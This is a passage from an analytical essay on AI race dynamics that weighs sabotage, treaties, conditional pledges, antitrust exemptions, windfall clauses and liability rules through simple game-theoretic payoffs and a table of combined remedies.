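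A state must also be willing to attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation, and that most past sabotage of this kind happened in wartime. Security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing a model but weak enough to let a rival government in. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that deterrence will be temporary, because better chips and algorithms make dangerous projects easier to build. It accepts that sabotage could lead to war but points out that an unrestrained race could too.

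A treaty could provide a less violent way to stop a project. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes proposals in which each signatory holds a key to the others' AI infrastructure and can halt their work by withholding it. This wouldn't stop a hidden data centre that runs without the keys, and a government could withhold its key to gain an advantage in an unrelated dispute.

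### Changing what developers expect

In an assurance game, developers need a reason to believe that the others will hold back. A pledge that binds nobody until enough developers have signed can provide one. In the two-developer game, a developer that signs alone is still free to race and gets 1, the same as if it had not signed, rather than the 0 it would get by holding back alone. If both sign and keep their word, each gets 3.

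A conditional pledge solves the problem of who goes first in either game, but it is enough only in an assurance game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer could sign, wait for the pledge to take effect and then race for a payoff of 5 instead of 3, so someone would still have to enforce it. Anthropic's conditional offer to slow down, quoted in Lawfare, is a partial pledge of this kind. To act on it, the companies would need to agree on a speed, a list of participants and a way to check compliance.

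Requiring only a few signatures lets the pledge start early but leaves outsiders free to race, while requiring everyone to sign lets any one developer block it. Gan finds that restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown. With three labs, a small slowdown by one leads the others to slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would have without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

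Public evidence of danger could also change expectations, if each developer knew that the others had seen it and taken it seriously. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that even a serious accident will not stop a race already under way, because the prize remains. Fear may even increase the urge to win. Suppose a developer thinks its own launch would carry a 10% chance of disaster and its rival's a 30% chance. If it would lose 100 points in a disaster, going first reduces its expected loss by 20 points. If it learns that it would lose 1,000, going first reduces its expected loss by 200. The evidence would encourage restraint only if it also weakened the developer's confidence that it was the safer of the two, or its belief that the rival would launch anyway.

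Companies may also need legal permission before they can reassure one another. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that getting an antitrust opinion in advance often takes months. A Senate bill from July 2026, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information or make agreements solely to reduce certain AI security risks. These include malicious code and attempts to copy a model's abilities, so the exemption would not clearly cover a joint limit on the speed of development. A broader exemption would remove the antitrust risk of joint restraint, but it could also protect a cartel, and it would not give a company that wanted to race any reason to stop.

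### How partial remedies combine

Two remedies can work together even if each would fail alone. Suppose the developers' discount factor is 0.9 and the chance of detecting a breach is 5%. In the table, inspectors raise that chance to 8%, and a windfall clause takes 0.6 points from a developer that races alone. The clause applies to profits, so a developer would owe the money even if nobody noticed its secret research.

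| Remedy | Gain from one breach | Expected later loss | Does restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.90 | No |
| Better inspection | 2.0 | 1.44 | No |
| Windfall clause | 1.4 | 0.90 | No |
| Both | 1.4 | 1.44 | Yes |

Dasdan expects a practical response to combine a consortium of leading powers, control of computing hardware, windfall clauses and safety research, but predicts that these partial measures will leave the problem largely intact. That prediction is a judgement about how large the improvements will be, and the table shows that small improvements can be enough if the developers are already close to the threshold.

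Other remedies overlap. In Gan's three-lab model, a perfect windfall clause would end the contest for the prize, and a perfect liability rule would make each lab count all the hazard it creates. Ending the contest alone reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, and full liability alone reduces it to 33%. Together they reduce it to 6%, so the second remedy adds much less than it would achieve alone. The two motives to race reinforce each other, because a lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives the prize three times as much weight relative to that hazard. If an unrestrained race has a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, ending the contest still closes 69% of the gap between racing and a common rule.

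Racing can also undo part of a safety improvement. If every lab in the model had to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the labs would raise the share used for capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would still fall, but only to 54%, compared with about 4% if a common rule also limited their speed. Gan therefore expects that the safety audits in the White House accord will not slow the race.

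A remedy sometimes has no effect because another condition is missing. The expected loss from a breach is a product of factors that include the chance of detection and the gain from mutual restraint, so it is zero if either factor is zero. Making developers more patient therefore won't help if nobody can detect a breach, and better inspectors won't help if developers gain nothing from mutual restraint. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater openness cannot sustain joint pacing if the firms think the danger is low, so they would first need evidence about the danger.

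The main obstacle can also change during an agreement. At the start of a pause, the hardest task may be convincing each side that the other will join. Later, it may be detecting a breach in time, because growing computing power shortens the response window, as in Gan's model of a pause between two countries.
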